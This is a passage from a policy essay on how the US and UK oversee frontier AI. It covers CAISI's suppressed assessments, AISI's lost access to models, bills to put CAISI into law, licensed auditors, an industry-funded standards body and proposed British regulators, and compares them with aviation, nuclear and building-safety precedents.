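In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, the part of its website that described CAISI's new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why. CAISI's partners can still publish test materials, as Scale AI did in October with the chemistry questions it had developed with the center. A company choosing a model can therefore read some of the test questions but not the government's assessment of any model.

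The clearest test of whether officials would use CAISI's evidence also came in June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most advanced models. CAISI had apparently tested the models days before Anthropic took them offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what they could do. But Transformer traced the decision to a struggle among people with influence over the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks, and concluded that the evaluations had little effect. CAISI also had little influence when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

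British ministers also faced political pressure over Huawei in 2020, but the NCSC published its technical reasoning on the day they announced the ban, so outsiders could compare the evidence with the decision. People outside the American government cannot make that comparison for Mythos, so they cannot tell whether officials ignored good evidence or had sound reasons to go beyond it.

In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some think this could bring the center more prominence and money. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the technology industry. The directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories also report to the president, but by law their assessments reach him "without change" and then go to Congress. An informal arrangement gives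 CAISI the president's attention without a legal guarantee that its findings will reach him unchanged or go to Congress.

### How AISI lost access

For part of 2026, the Trump administration blocked AISI's access to the newest American models, despite the institute's expertise and Britain's intelligence alliance with the United States.

MPs were already worried about Britain's wider dependence. In July the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that the country "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technologies. The committee wanted a strategy for building British capabilities in AI and other fields. That would help AISI only if British companies came close to the American leaders, since it would still have to test the models that people in Britain use.

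A law compelling developers to give AISI access would not have solved this problem either, because an American company under orders from Washington would have had to break one country's law or the other's. The best protection is probably a written agreement between the two governments that keeps testing going when they disagree about exports. AISI and CAISI already have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and testing, but it did not prevent the interruption.

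### Putting CAISI into statute or moving it

On 25 June the House science committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte to put CAISI into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill would let Congress give the center up to $20 million. Some members wanted more, but a House rule kept the committee from exceeding that amount. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, told Transformer that the bill would let CAISI do much the same work "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

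A statute would make it harder for an administration to dismantle CAISI the way one dismantled the Cyber Safety Review Board, but statutes did not protect Astin's job or the Office of Technology Assessment's budget. CAISI would benefit more from a clause that set deadlines for publishing its assessments. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, such a clause is also legally safer than a ban on dismissing the director.

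The bill would also have the government study whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Some committee members have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, Defense or State, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth. That argument resembles the one for taking offshore safety away from Britain's energy department after Piper Alpha. But the alternatives have conflicts of interest too. The Department of Energy has supercomputing agreements with AI companies and relies on their models for its Genesis Mission, and the military is a large customer. The Building Safety Regulator's departure from HSE is also a warning that moving an agency does not add trained staff.

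### Standards with compulsory audits

Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed that NIST write standards for AI and that developers undergo mandatory audits against them. The Pentagon similarly requires contractors to follow NIST's cybersecurity rules and assesses whether they do. Under Cantwell's proposal, companies and auditors would know the requirements in advance, and NIST would not have to enforce them.

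The plan depends on having good standards to audit against. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which former AI advisers at the NSA and NIST helped write, argues that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Models become too capable for existing benchmarks, evaluators often don't report the uncertainty in their results, and a one-time certificate is inadequate for a system that keeps changing. The audits could therefore begin by checking what developers record and disclose, and leave pass marks for dangerous abilities until later.

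### A body paid for by the industry

In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that American stockbrokers pay for. It writes their rules, examines their firms and can fine them or bar them from the business, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Bessent had helped develop.

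Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for release in the United States. If a developer released a major model every four months, a 30-day review would take up a quarter of each cycle, which is tight but possible. A review that took over 30 weeks, as the Building Safety Regulator's did in 2025, would still be running when the next model was ready.

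INPO is the nearest precedent among the safety agencies. Its peer inspections of nuclear plants worked partly because the NRC could close a plant. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives FINRA the same kind of support. An AI body would need the support of a public agency with equivalent powers, and CAISI doesn't have those powers.

The Council on Foreign Relations article accepts the FINRA model in principle but lists several difficulties. Credit-rating agencies were paid by the companies whose debt they rated, and public trust in them collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to avoid this by giving its public governors a majority over industry representatives, though critics worry that the public governors may develop conflicts of interest too. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for spies, and foreign governments might not trust an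 American institution funded by the industry.

The article proposes that only money from outside the AI industry pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, while companies could pay for shared testing tools. This would have helped at the Building Research Establishment, where manufacturers paid for their own fire tests. But Hassabis's company would be among those under review, so who governs the body matters more than its resemblance to FINRA.

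### A commission or a security agency

Sunstein models his proposed AI Regulatory Commission on the NRC. A commission with legal powers could demand evidence and refuse a release, so it would be clear what happens after a bad test. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, however, its members would have little protection from dismissal, and opponents can cite the complaint in Trump's order that the NRC is too cautious. An AI commission would also have to refuse applications on much weaker evidence than the NRC, which drew on decades of reactor engineering when it set its requirements.

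The technology policy analyst Martijn Rasser has proposed a narrower statutory agency that would review models for security risks. Britain built something similar for telecoms equipment, with the Huawei evaluation centre and the later power to restrict suppliers. A security agency could use classified evidence on biological or cyber weapons and would have clearer grounds for refusing a model than a general regulator would.

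Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that the administration's current approach of treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. His criticism would also apply to a security agency. NIST's face recognition tests support his point, because they showed gaps between demographic groups that a security review might never have measured or published.

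### A British regulator separate from AISI

On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed an AI Safety and Security Bill for the next session of the British Parliament and a new regulator alongside AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the regulator could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause risky training or testing, delay or forbid releases, and suspend services already in use. A material change to a model's abilities, safeguards or uses would trigger a new assessment. That would address one of the failures on the 737 MAX, where Boeing strengthened MCAS after the FAA had formed its view of it.

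The committee's plan closely matches what Britain already does in telecoms, where the NCSC advises, ministers decide and Ofcom enforces. The same separation should let developers stay candid with AISI, as long as the law specifies what AISI may pass on. Otherwise, developers would have to assume that anything they told AISI could reach the regulator.

Other parliamentarians want a regulator with a wider remit. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that no single body coordinates AI regulation. It proposed an independent body with powers to write codes of practice and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Its concerns included discrimination, privacy and the use of AI to discipline workers, most of which AISI does not test for.

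Existing regulators are less keen. At least 13 British regulators already deal with AI in some form. In February, officials from Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission told the same committee that they would prefer a coordinating body, because regulators who know a sector are best placed to judge how people use AI in it. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reported that the equality commission's budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair called equivalent to a 35% cut. The officials also conceded that none of their organisations can refuse approval to a new AI product.

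Both sides have a point, because they describe different jobs. Sector regulators can judge whether a hospital uses a model safely, but none of them could judge whether the same model would help someone attack a power grid. If a new regulator dealt only with dangers that arise before anyone puts a model to a particular use, it would not need to take over the other 13 regulators' work. It would still compete with them and AISI for the same few specialists.

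The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so its reply is due by mid-January 2027. In his proposals at the end of November, Burnham endorsed independent checks on developers, but he offered companies AISI's help and did not announce a regulator. AISI will instead publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

### Working through the case of licensed auditors

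The most detailed American plan for outside checks is in the draft Great American AI Act, by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, authorise $100 million for it, and put it in charge of licensing private organisations to audit frontier developers. Each developer would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft has stalled, mainly because it would override too many state AI laws for most Democrats to accept, though Congress could still pass the auditing part separately. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed auditing and independent evaluators among his principles for AI legislation in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

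If each developer pays its own auditor, the auditor has the same reason to be lenient as Arthur Andersen had at Enron. Funding audits through a levy on developers would weaken that reason. Brundage and colleagues put the price of a months-long AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more. A yearly levy of $5 million on each of six developers would raise $30 million. If each developer's audit cost $1 million, $24 million would remain for CAISI to check the audits, which is more than its entire current funding. The levy would be a small expense for large developers.

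A levy does not help much if developers still choose their auditors. There are so few frontier developers that an auditor might have only two large clients, and losing one would cost it half its income. CAISI could assign auditors from the licensed list and rotate them every few years. However, a new auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems and will miss things its predecessor knew. Keeping both auditors for one model release would reduce this problem.

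The UK Accreditation Service's failure before the Grenfell fire showed that a body can license firms without properly checking their work. To check an auditor's work, CAISI would need the right to see the auditor's raw records, and access to the same version of the model so that it could repeat a sample of the tests. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked in the Associated Press report what role government testing would have if companies hire their own evaluators. The FAA's loss of expertise suggests that CAISI should keep running some complete evaluations itself so that it can still judge other people's.

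The draft is weakest on what happens after a bad finding, because an AI developer could read its auditor's warning and release the model anyway. The NTSB's recommendations are not binding either, but the Transportation Secretary must respond to those addressed to the department, and the FAA can turn a recommendation into an order. Even without a regulator, Congress could require the developer to send CAISI a written reply before release, and federal agencies could refuse to buy a model with an unresolved serious finding.

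Congress would also have to decide whether injured people could use an audit report in court. If audit reports, unlike NTSB reports, were admissible, a developer that ignored a warning would face a financial risk, but its engineers would be more guarded with the auditor. Since no American agency can currently force a developer to act on an audit, it makes sense to admit the auditor's findings and protect what individual employees say.

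The White House accord that six companies signed in September gives developers much more control. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company chooses its own auditor and reviews its own compliance. The accord will at least show within weeks which audit firms are willing to do this work and how much the developers let them see.

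### Where AI differs from the older technologies

AI models change within months, so any approval should expire quickly and lapse after a material change. Careful records of what a tester examined matter even more in AI than in aviation, because an old result stays useful only if someone can tell how the current model differs from the one tested.

The FAA knows that an airliner will carry passengers between airports, but a developer cannot list everything that customers will do with a general model, particularly when it works as an agent that carries out many steps by itself. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, which could miss a serious mistake along the way. No institute can test every use, so it should concentrate on abilities that are dangerous in almost any setting. For the rest,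 sector regulators could share a common framework like the NCSC's.

AI evaluators have a few years of incident records, and developers often disclose incidents only when they choose to, so HSE's numerical limits on risk do not transfer to AI. Evaluators can still rely on good practice, as HSE does, and use confidential reporting like NASA's. Both become more useful as records accumulate, so there is little reason to wait for a disaster before adopting them.

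**There are few developers, and most are outside Britain.** The small number makes oversight easier in one respect, because AISI could know every frontier developer well, whereas HSE could never visit every British employer. Jurisdiction is harder, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted. Britain could bar untested models from its market, but shutting out a leading American one could cost more than removing Huawei's equipment. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) also reported that Trump has rejected the need for international guardrails. A British regulator should therefore have the power to refuse a model, but expect to use it rarely and rely mostly on disclosure.

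Even that power does not reach a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone can copy such a model, and the committee pointed out that Chinese developers increasingly release theirs this way. An HSE inspector can stop a dangerous machine after it has started, but nobody can reliably recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it. The case for prior approval in AI is therefore strongest for publishing weights, because a regulator cannot undo it. Approval would be needed only for that decision, not for every model and update.

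AI developers pay far more than the state, so an AI institute cannot realistically expect staff to stay for their whole careers, as they have at the weapons laboratories. It can still keep a small permanent staff who have run evaluations themselves, hire others for a few years, and borrow specialists part-time, as the NCSC does.
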